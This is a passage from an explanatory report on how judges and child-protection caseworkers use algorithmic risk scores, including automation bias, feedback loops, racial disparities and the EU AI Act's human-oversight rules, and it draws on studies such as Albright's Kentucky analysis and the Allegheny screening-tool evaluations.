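| The tool's estimate, and then the true outcome | 0.249 | 0.221 |
| The tool alone | 0.197 | 0.177 |

Without the tool, people judging defendants did no better than someone who always answers 50%. The tool improved their estimates, but they would have done better still by copying it. Even the best group only did as well as someone who ignores the profiles and always answers 30%, which was close to the base rate.

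Showing people the true outcome after each case made them worse at estimating risk. After the first outcome, many people judging defendants began answering 0% or 100%, and the share who gave the same estimate as the tool fell from 43% to an average of 26%. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, learning the right answers had helped people tell a good AI assistant from a bad one. The difference may be that reasoning questions have a definite answer, whereas a defendant with a 30% risk will either come back to court or not, and neither result shows that 30% was wrong. Judges who hear how their cases turned out could also mistakenly conclude that such an estimate was wrong.

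People also couldn't tell how well they or the tool were doing. In every group, their confidence was either unrelated to their accuracy or higher when they were less accurate. The same was true of their opinions of the tool. They didn't generally rely on the tool more when its estimates were better, and three of the five groups that saw its estimates for defendants relied on it less.

Some of these tests were very demanding. Everyone judging defendants used the same tool, and its accuracy varied between participants only because each saw a different set of 40 cases. Most participants never learned the outcomes. The researchers also graded each estimate by what the defendant went on to do, which nobody could have known from the profile. The results don't show that people would miss a really bad tool. But judges often lack information about outcomes too, so it is risky to rely on them to notice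 when a score is wrong.

The tool also influenced people differently depending on the defendant's race, which the profiles mentioned but the tool didn't use. When it estimated a higher risk than the average unaided guess, people gave its estimate a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants but only 0.12 for white ones.

Participants in these experiments only estimated risk, whereas a judge must also consider the harm of jailing someone who may be innocent. In a later experiment with 2,140 people, the same researchers found that seeing a score changed how heavily people weighed risk against other aims. A score could therefore lead to worse decisions even if it made estimates of risk more accurate.

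### Judging first

In Green and Chen's experiment, people who gave their own estimate before seeing the tool's did best. Among those who saw the tool's estimate straight away, departures from it were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Judging first reduced this gap to 0.6 points.

About two-thirds of the improvement among people who judged first came before they saw the tool's estimate for that defendant. Their first estimates had a Brier score of 0.228, compared with 0.250 for people who never saw the tool. Judging first may therefore not have helped mainly by making people think for themselves. Green and Chen suggest that people had learned from the tool over the earlier cases, as they did from the accurate algorithm in the moving dots experiment. If the tool had been biased, they might have learned its bias.

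In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's sometimes mistaken verdict before or after making their own judgement. Their 150 participants in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low, which is a judgement about the past rather than a prediction of reoffending. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement first. The researchers had written the AI's verdicts, and the third one contradicted the witnesses.

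In that third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong verdict. Those who judged first then saw the verdict and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of their final answers were right, compared with 34.2% for the group that saw the verdict first, and this difference could be due to chance. Only a sixth of all participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict, so many of the others must have chosen "medium", which was also wrong.

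A second experiment, in which 260 people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 across nine cases, gave a similar result. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict gave an average rating of 18, and those who had already seen it gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Once everyone had seen the AI's verdicts, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right.

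Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice helps less than it seems to. In their first experiment, seeing correct advice first raised the share of people who got both of the other cases right from 35% to 63%, but they found no significant benefit in the second. However, they had removed the ambiguous witness statements from the second experiment, so people needed less help.

Judging before seeing the score therefore protects a judge's first judgement but not necessarily the final decision. To make better use of that first judgement, a court could keep it on record and ask someone else to examine the cases where judge and tool disagree, as Agudo and colleagues propose. This would be hard to fit into a five-minute hearing.

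Agudo and colleagues modelled their procedure on RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk of prisoners in Catalonia. They cite figures showing that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The two figures describe different groups, so they don't establish that officials follow the system blindly. If RisCanvi rates most prisoners as low risk and most of those prisoners don't reoffend, officials could be right to agree with it nearly every time. Some high-risk prisoners may also have avoided reoffending because officials took precautions.

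### A recommendation without new information

Unlike online volunteers, judges can face public blame for what a defendant does. A change in Kentucky's law let researchers study how this affects judges' use of a score. Before June 2011, court officers could tell judges over the phone whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. The new law kept the same risk checklist but recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

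In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases to measure the recommendation's added effect. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the change only about a third of them got lenient bail, meaning release without having to pay. Afterward, that share rose by 15 percentage points compared with high-risk defendants, whose treatment barely changed.

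This first comparison can't isolate the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright dealt with this by looking at defendants close to the boundaries between levels:

1. After the change, defendants just below the high-risk line were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it.
2. Before the change, the gap had been 6.5 points, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and fewer defendants below the line had felony convictions. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 points.
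3. At the line between low and moderate risk, the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the change and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases.
4. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

Just above the line, 16% of defendants got lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30–40%. An earlier draft and McKay's article put it at about 50%. The estimate depends on less than three months of data from before the change and on the assumption that judges ignored the risk level equally often at both lines.

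Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges reputational cover. In a simplified version of the paper's model, a judge sets money bail if

chance of misconduct × blame for a lenient mistake > chance of detention × cost of detention.

Suppose a judge estimates that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and rates the blame for it at 10. Money bail would have a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, a downside the judge rates at 3. The expected blame from release is 2 (20% of 10) and the expected downside of money bail is 1.5 (50% of 3), so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation and the blame falls to 7, the expected blame drops to 1.4 and the judge releases the same defendant, even though the estimated risk is still 20%.

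The clearest support comes from people facing misdemeanour charges who scored zero on the checklist. Any judge could see that their risk was low, so the label gave judges no new information. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

That rules out new information as the main cause, but it doesn't prove that judges were worried about blame. Some may have felt they ought to follow the legislature's recommendation, and others may have found it easier to follow it than to give a reason for overriding it. Anchoring on the score is a poor explanation because the score hadn't changed.

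The legislature also chose the cutoff for recommending lenient bail. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, but it recommended lenient bail for all scores below 14. It wanted fewer people in jail and used the score to push judges in that direction. With the same checklist and a lower cutoff, it could have pushed them the other way.

### One recommendation, different judges

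Judges treated Black and white defendants differently even when the recommendations were the same. In the 2024 draft of the paper, Albright estimated that the change raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk had received lenient bail at similar rates. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail if every judge had followed the recommendation, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

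Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges rather than within each judge's decisions. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, regardless of the defendant's race. Albright suggests that the recommendation may give judges less protection from political criticism in racially mixed counties, but those counties also differ in many other ways. The 2025 version leaves this analysis out of its main text.

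The draft also cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of risk scores in Virginia for a similar finding, that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score. According to Green and Chen, the tools in Kentucky and Virginia brought no significant and lasting increase in releases, because judges often overrode recommendations for release and relied on the tools less over time. Albright's data cover about two years under the new law, so they can't show whether the effect of the recommendation lasted longer.

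### Elections and a randomised trial

If judges follow scores partly to avoid blame, they should follow them more closely when blame would hurt them most. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found this pattern among judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. An anchoring effect would not explain this timing. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that the judges had become better at using the tool.

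Recent events can also lead judges to depart from a score. Esthappan and Albright both cite an earlier study by the same three researchers, in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The news may have made such crimes easier to imagine, as with Tversky and Kahneman's overturned car, or it may have reminded judges of the consequences they could face for a lenient mistake. Either way, the change was not based on the scores of the people being judged.

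*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, a judge received three scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, which cover missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The judge also received a recommendation, which a fixed formula derived from the scores and the county's policies. In the other cases, the judge received neither. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on whether to require cash bail.

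Random selection avoids the main weakness of the Kentucky study, which had to compare decisions before and after a date on which several things changed. But the Dane County judge always received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of having a recommendation as protection from blame.

### Scores as reasons

A judge can also decide first and then use the score to defend the decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there. Many doubted that the scores were accurate but still used them when it suited them.

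One judge admitted citing the score to justify decisions that victims opposed, such as not jailing the defendant. In the court Esthappan observed, judges opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score was politically awkward, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave other reasons.

Judges also overruled scores that clashed with their own view of a case. One described ignoring the high score of a 62-year-old who had a long criminal record but was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Esthappan later saw the same judge jail a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool didn't take into account. These overrides may have been sensible, since they relied on facts that the score treated badly or left out. But they still made the outcome depend on how the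 judge felt about particular charges, which the tools were supposed to prevent.

Esthappan argues that judges used the scores mainly to legitimise harsh decisions. The interviews are more mixed, since the clearest admission concerns a lenient decision. Judges do have a political incentive to be harsh, because nobody holds them responsible for jailing someone who would have done no harm. But judges may not know, or may not want to say, what influenced them, so interviews can't establish how often they use scores to legitimise their decisions.

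Some of the judges also relied on scores without looking for cover or an excuse. One said a number was most useful when there was no time to read the file. A wrong number could easily have led that judge to a wrong decision.

### Telling the explanations apart

A judge whose decisions match the scores may be anchoring on them, deferring to avoid blame, or citing them for decisions that would have been the same anyway. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. That figure fits all three explanations, and it would also fit a good tool whose advice careful judges had reached independently. The explanations make different predictions:

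| | Anchoring | Deferring to avoid blame | Justifying a decision already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's private estimate of risk | Moves towards the score | Need not change | Does not change |
| Effect of an election or a scandal | Little or none | Judges follow the recommendation more closely where it protects them | Judges cite the score more often, but decide as before |
| If the court withdrew the score | Decisions would change | Decisions would change | Judges would give other reasons |

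The experiments with the public fit the first column, although reasonable trust could explain much of their results. The evidence from Kentucky and the elections fits the second column better, and some of Esthappan's interviews fit the third, but one judge may behave in all three ways.

The remedies differ too. Writing down an estimate before seeing the score might help a judge who anchors on it. It would do little for a judge who fears blame, and could make matters worse by leaving written proof that the judge had doubts about a defendant who later committed a crime. That judge needs some protection when departing from a recommendation for good reasons, or a better recommendation to begin with. Neither change would affect a judge who only wants a justification. To detect this, a court would have to compare how often each judge cites the score when it supports the decision and when it doesn't.

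None of the court studies recorded what judges privately thought the risk was. In a trial like Dane County's, researchers could ask judges for a confidential estimate before and after they see the score, and randomly add a recommendation to only some of the scores. If the estimates moved with the score, that would point to anchoring or to reasonable trust in the tool. If only the decisions moved, and only when there was a recommendation, the judge was probably deferring to it.

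## Child-maltreatment scores and the caseworkers who question them

Child-protection agencies have even more control over the records behind their risk scores than judges have over the records behind theirs. The scores often predict whether a child will enter foster care, which usually happens only after the agency investigates the family and a court orders the child's removal.

American agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*), and they can't visit every family. Staff have minutes to decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending an investigator. If they screen it out, the family often never learns that anyone reported them.

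### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports suspected maltreatment, a screener can look up the county's records on the people involved, including earlier reports, criminal history, public benefits and mental-health care. These records have hundreds of fields and the screener has little time, so the tool condenses them into a score from 1 to 20 for the child at highest risk.

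The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would be removed from home. The screener saw the higher of the two scores. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool also flagged the report, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. The county does not use the score for the most serious allegations, such as sexual abuse, because the law requires an investigation.

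Douglas County, Colorado, uses a similar tool, which calculates the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years, based on 460 pieces of information about the family's past. The calculation leaves out the new allegation, which caseworkers read themselves. When researchers studied the tool, children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and even those with the highest possible score, 20, had only a 35% chance.

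### Predicting the agency's own decisions

Nobody can observe maltreatment directly in most homes, so developers predict a substitute for it. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that the county stopped predicting new reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The county switched to predicting removal from the home, which is a better sign of serious danger. But removal depends partly on the county's own actions, whereas new reports come from people such as teachers or neighbours.

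A hypothetical example shows how this could create a feedback loop. Suppose that children in an eastern and a western neighbourhood are in equal danger, but their scores lead the agency to investigate 80% of reports from the east and 40% from the west. If 10% of investigations end in removal, and courts later remove 2% of the children whom the agency screened out, the removal rates are 8.4% in the east and 5.2% in the west. A model trained on all the reports would learn that eastern children are 1.6 times as likely to be removed, and would give them higher scores.

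Training the model only on investigated families would fix the problem in this example, because 10% of them lose a child in each neighbourhood. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes Allegheny's tool this way, as predicting removal if the county investigates. But the fix works only if the investigated families are typical of their neighbourhoods. If screeners investigate only the most alarming western reports, the west will look too dangerous instead.

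The model's inputs can also amplify bias. These tools get most of their predictive power from a household's earlier contact with child protection. If a high score leads to an investigation, that investigation becomes part of the family's history and may raise its next score, whatever the investigator found.

Several things slow the feedback loop. Allegheny's investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't anchor their view of a family. Douglas County's model learned from Denver-area records that excluded Douglas County, so the county's own decisions could not feed back into it. Allegheny's first model learned from reports made between 2010 and 2014, before the tool existed. The county re-estimated the model in November 2018, but removals were counted over the two years after a report, so that version could have had complete outcomes only for reports from the tool's first three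 months. Each later update, however, can include more records that the tool has influenced.

The feedback loop is more direct when the people who see the score also decide the outcome it predicts. Some agencies use Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback during investigations. The tool predicts whether the agency will confirm another case of maltreatment within 12 months, and flags children whose predicted risk is above 50%. Caseworkers and a supervisor then review each flagged child's file more closely before deciding whether to confirm maltreatment.

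Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties, before and after agencies adopted risk-scoring tools. Confirmations of maltreatment fell by about 1% overall but rose among high-risk children. The feedback loop would produce such a rise, but closer reviews could also have uncovered more real maltreatment. The tools were meant partly to reduce later confirmations, but they did not.

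### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Deliberately giving screeners wrong scores would be unethical when a child may be in danger, but a software fault in Allegheny County did this by accident. For more than a year after the model launched, the fault often fed it wrong information, such as zeros for counts that should have been higher. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to test whether screeners followed wrong scores. They compared 12,680 reports from before the launch with 10,946 from afterwards, excluding those the county had to investigate.

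Screeners' decisions moved towards the tool's assessments. Among reports that warranted a flag, the share that screeners investigated rose from 65% to 77%, while for the rest it fell from 61% to 49%. The rates had been similar in 2015 and early 2016, so these changes probably didn't continue an older trend.

The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been. Only 22% of the displayed scores were exactly right, although most of the others were close. The table compares reports with wrong scores to reports that had the same correct score and displayed it:

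| Displayed score | Share of reports | Odds of an investigation | Odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 1 | 1 |
| Too low | 53% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Too high | 24% | 1.2 | 1.2 (could be chance) |

Screeners investigated more of the reports whose scores were too low than they would have if they had followed the scores blindly. The last column suggests that they were right to, because these families turned out to need help more often. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that screeners avoided errors of omission.

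However, the fault did not affect families at random. Those whose displayed scores were too low were in more danger than their correct scores indicated, so screeners might have investigated even more of them if they had seen the correct scores. The researchers can't check this without knowing which earlier reports would have received wrong scores, and nobody has managed to reproduce the fault. The results show that screeners did not follow the scores blindly, but the wrong scores may still have had some influence on them.

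Of the 2,849 reports that should have displayed a flag, 1,958 did not, yet screeners investigated these about as often as the others. After adjustment for other differences, a missing flag lowered the odds of an investigation by about 20%. The supervisor rule therefore can't explain most of the rise from 65% to 77%. Many of the reports missing a flag still displayed a fairly high score, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may also have made screeners pay more attention to a family's history.

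The clearest hint of automation bias comes from reports that displayed a flag by mistake. The odds that screeners would investigate them were about 2.4 times those for similar reports with correct scores, and these investigations led to services less often. This suggests errors of commission, but there were only 41 such reports, and the results did not meet the researchers' strict standard of statistical significance. Alternatively, the screeners may have doubted the flag but preferred not to argue with a supervisor, as some judges follow a recommendation to avoid blame.

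Fogliato and colleagues suggest some reasons why screeners resisted the wrong scores. The screeners still heard or read the allegation itself, and they could open the original records, where the family's history was correct even when the model had received zeros. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later may be less able to spot a wrong score, but the study can't test this or separate the possible causes.

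The tool did not explain its scores. If it had listed the inputs, screeners might have found the fault by noticing a zero beside a family with a long history. But they might also have decided that they no longer needed to open the records.

### Overheard in Douglas County

Decisions alone don't show what people thought of a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the scores. The teams with access discussed the family before looking at the score, following the common advice to form a judgement before seeing the model's.

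The caseworkers never criticised a score that matched their view. They took it as reassurance and moved on. This could make them overconfident, because the score draws on much of the same family history they had just read.

The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but dismissed the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team treated an 8 as unimportant, even though it meant that the child had less than a 5% chance of removal. The screen also showed these percentages, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. On a scale from 1 to 20, people can easily read a 10 as a 50% chance, so showing the percentage more prominently might have helped.

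When the caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually explained it away. They said the tool gave too much weight to old problems and too little to recent events, such as a divorce or a parent stopping medication. They suspected it also weighed alcohol too heavily. They pointed out that it had no information on how trustworthy the caller was or what help the family was already getting. In one case, a mother had injured her child in a fight. A caseworker guessed that the score would have been 1 if the family had had no criminal record, because the tool didn't take the injury into account.

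Much of this criticism was fair, since the tool didn't factor in the new allegation. But the caseworkers knew little about how it worked, and some admitted they had not read the training materials. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, although the model didn't use criminal records.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, one member asked the others to reconsider cuts on the child that nobody could explain for certain. In the second, a team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency was already looking into another report about the child. When they saw a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that report and suggested combining the two.

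The count of two changes in 207 reports overstates how much the caseworkers resisted the scores, because some teams could not see a score. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, but the test was weak. The odds of an investigation could have been about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1 and still fallen within the margin of error. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

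The transcripts come from a larger randomized trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues describe the tool's overall effect as modest. Teams with access to the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The two changed decisions fit this pattern. Both moved towards more intervention, perhaps because caseworkers, like judges, fear blame for a lenient mistake.

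### The colour red

Another large county in the western United States also offers a test of whether people attend mainly to extreme scores. Its screen shows each score with a colour, from green for very low risk to red for very high. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared reports just either side of each colour change, where the model's estimates were nearly the same. Crossing from orange to red made an investigation more likely. Most other colour changes had no clear effect, though crossing from very low to low risk unexpectedly made an investigation less likely.

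If people react mainly at the top of the scale, a model's errors there will do the most harm. Mistakenly raising a score from 17 to 18 could lead to an investigation, even though raising one from 10 to 12 may change nothing.

The same study compared morning teams, whose software could display the score, with afternoon teams, whose software could not. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more cases to a less intrusive assessment. These effects were modest and faded over time, even though teams came to consult the score more often. The evidence is shaky because morning teams investigated 48% of reports after the launch and afternoon teams 37%, and unreliable time stamps prevented the researchers from checking how large that gap was before the launch.

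### More placements in Northampton County

The score had a stronger effect in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The county's tool predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home within a year, and a county official put the chance at about 1% for children in the lowest risk group and 38% for those in the highest. During an early trial, described in LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co*, front-line screeners did not see the score. Supervisors used it to check reports that screeners wanted to drop, and they did not have to read the file if the score was 8 or lower.

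That rule saves time, but it removes the second human check for cases the model scores as low-risk. If the screener overlooks a danger and the score is also too low, the agency will find out only if someone reports the child again.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a later randomized evaluation there, covering 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months. Supervisors received the score alongside the usual records for some referrals. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

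This is the most direct evidence that a score can change the outcome it predicts. The model predicts placement, and showing supervisors its score led to more placements among the children it had ranked highest. If the county trained the next model on these records, high-scoring children would appear to be at greater risk than before, and the old model would appear more accurate than it was. This would amplify bias if some of the extra placements were unnecessary, but if supervisors had previously missed real danger to these children, the new records would be more accurate.

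Supervisors in Northampton may have had more reason to use the score than the teams in Douglas County. The supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer attention, and a ranking can help with that, whereas the teams had already discussed each family before they saw a score. But the counties, tools and decisions differed in so many ways that the comparison can't show why the results differed.

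### Whether fewer reports mean safer children

Baron and colleagues think their results suggest that algorithms can improve targeting. The fall in later reports supports this if it happened because the right children got help, but it could have had other causes.

The simplest explanation for a fall in later reports is that a child in foster care is no longer at home to be mistreated there. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-scoring children would normally be reported again within a year. If the agency places ten more of the 100, chosen at random, in foster care for that year, about four of those reports will never be made. Reports then fall by about 10% even though targeting has not improved.

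Services could have a similar effect on the records. A teacher who knows that a family already has a caseworker may see no need to call the hotline. In Colorado, caseworkers can also address a new concern within an open assessment instead of starting another. But services also put families in contact with more professionals, who might report problems that nobody would otherwise have seen. The number of later reports could therefore rise or fall while the danger to the child stayed the same.

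Evaluations of the Allegheny tool depend on similar measures. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted decisions to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and decisions to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Their second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), treated fewer later reports and fewer removals as improvements, but in Northampton, more placements among high-risk children counted towards better targeting. More removals can mean that an agency is finding endangered children or that it is taking too many, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

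Haim and Vaithianathan's results show how unreliable later reports can be as a measure. In one comparison, the rate of new reports within 720 days was about three percentage points lower with the tool than without it. In another, 56% of children were reported again when teams had used the tool, compared with 51% when they had not. The records end less than 720 days after the tool's launch, so the families it scored had less time to be reported again, which alone could explain the apparent drop in the first comparison.

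A better test needs an outcome that the agency doesn't decide, such as the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used. In their randomized trial with 4,681 cases in a Colorado county, some teams could consult a score before deciding whether to investigate. Access to the score reduced children's hospitalizations for injuries by six percentage points, or 29%, which implies a fall from about 21% to 15%. The share of families investigated did not change, so the improvement must have come from better choices about which families to investigate.

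The teams achieved this without simply following the score. They investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, but the children they investigated were at greater risk of harm than those chosen without the tool. Their notes suggest that this worked because the score condensed the family's history into one number, so they spent more of their discussion on the new allegation and on who had custody. Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule forcing teams to investigate every child who scored above some threshold would probably not have helped, because the teams were good at recognising high-scoring children who would come to no harm.

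This is strong evidence that people can judge better with a score than without one, even when they often disagree with it. But the effect is surprisingly large for a tool that didn't change the number of investigations, so another trial should check it. The workers had also helped design the tool and knew what information it left out, unlike many caseworkers in Douglas County. Similar hospital data for Northampton would show whether its additional placements made children safer.

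### Critics and racial gaps

Many critics object to these tools even if caseworkers use them carefully. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks argues that such systems turn existing inequality into higher scores for poor people. The Allegheny tool, for example, uses data about families that comes partly from public services. A parent who relies on public mental-health care appears in the county's records, while one who pays a private therapist may not. An Associated Press investigation found that the tool might flag parents with disabilities more often, and the US Justice Department began looking into it.

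The evidence supports the critics' case against the score more than their case against the decisions people made with it. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the tool alone had chosen which reports Allegheny investigated, it would have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. When screeners made the decisions using the tool, the gap was nine points, the same as before its launch. Between children in poor neighbourhoods and other children, the gap would have been 11 points if the tool had chosen, but was about one point when screeners did.

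Rittenhouse and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found that the tool narrowed the racial gap. Before the launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. This gap fell by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among reports with the highest scores, where investigation was usually the default. The overall gap later grew again, but the reduction among the highest scores lasted. Fogliato and colleagues' estimate for flagged reports also suggested a smaller gap, but it was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

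The racial gap in removals within three months also fell by about half, although the more careful of two estimates was only weakly significant. Investigators never saw the score, so screeners must have sent them a different mix of families. Vaithianathan helped develop the tools, which is another reason to want independent evaluations.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer mistakes for both groups. They counted a decision to screen out a report as a mistake if the child entered foster care within six months. Such mistakes fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Because this measure again depends on removal, a decision that wrongly left a child at home counts as correct if nobody calls again.

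Eiermann found that after agencies adopted tools for use during investigations, confirmations of maltreatment fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among poor children. A tool can therefore reduce racial and ethnic disparities while increasing economic ones.

The critics' strongest point may be that a model trained to predict removal to foster care can learn racial disparities from investigators' decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in Michigan that found reports involving Black children to be 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports involving white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Screeners accounted for at most 19% of that disparity, and investigators for most of the rest. Hiding the score from investigators prevents it from influencing them, but the model can still learn their bias.

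Developers could instead train or test their models on injuries recorded by hospitals. These records are also biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to suspect abuse if the child was Black and to overlook it if the child was white. Counting all serious injuries, whether or not a doctor had attributed them to abuse, would avoid some of this bias but miss most neglect, which is the subject of the majority of Allegheny's reports.

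## European law on human oversight and feedback loops

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has rules on both parts of the feedback loop, people's overreliance on a risk score and the score's effect on later records. As of December 2026, these rules do not yet apply to any risk score. For now, the main protection comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision, even when a bank makes the final choice.

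### Oversight under Article 14

The AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. It divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

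- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell people when it makes or supports decisions about them.

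The second item on the list requires the provider to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't necessarily protect them from it, as Vicente and Matute's mixed results with warnings suggest. The power to override is also a limited safeguard, since people who judge a case before seeing the AI's assessment often abandon a correct answer after seeing it.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities. For risk scores, the Act lets providers and deployers decide how a person should check the output.

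### Loops without continuous learning

If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The restriction to systems that continue to learn matters because many risk-scoring models don't. A child-protection model, for example, may stay unchanged for years, but a biased score can still prompt an investigation that becomes part of the input to the family's next score and raises it.

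Other parts of the Act may fill this gap. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) discusses why systems that don't keep learning may still fall under Article 15's general duty of appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs, and this duty isn't limited to systems that keep learning. A provider that retrains a model every year on new records would therefore have to consider how the old model affected those records.

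To do this well, the provider would need to know where people had looked for incidents and how often, as with the correction for police patrols. The deployer may be the only one with that information. Deployers must ensure that the input data they control is relevant and representative, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But a child-protection score may predict an outcome two years away, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months could no longer tell which outcomes the score had influenced.

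The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lets deployers, as well as providers, use sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could then compare scores between ethnic groups, but a difference wouldn't show whether the groups differ in risk or whether officials had investigated one of them more closely.

### Which scores count as high-risk

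The Act lists most high-risk uses in an appendix called Annex III, and the European Commission has published examples of what falls inside and outside it. The table shows how the rules treat some of the scores most relevant here:

| Risk output | Treatment under the AI Act | Date from which the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction that someone will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
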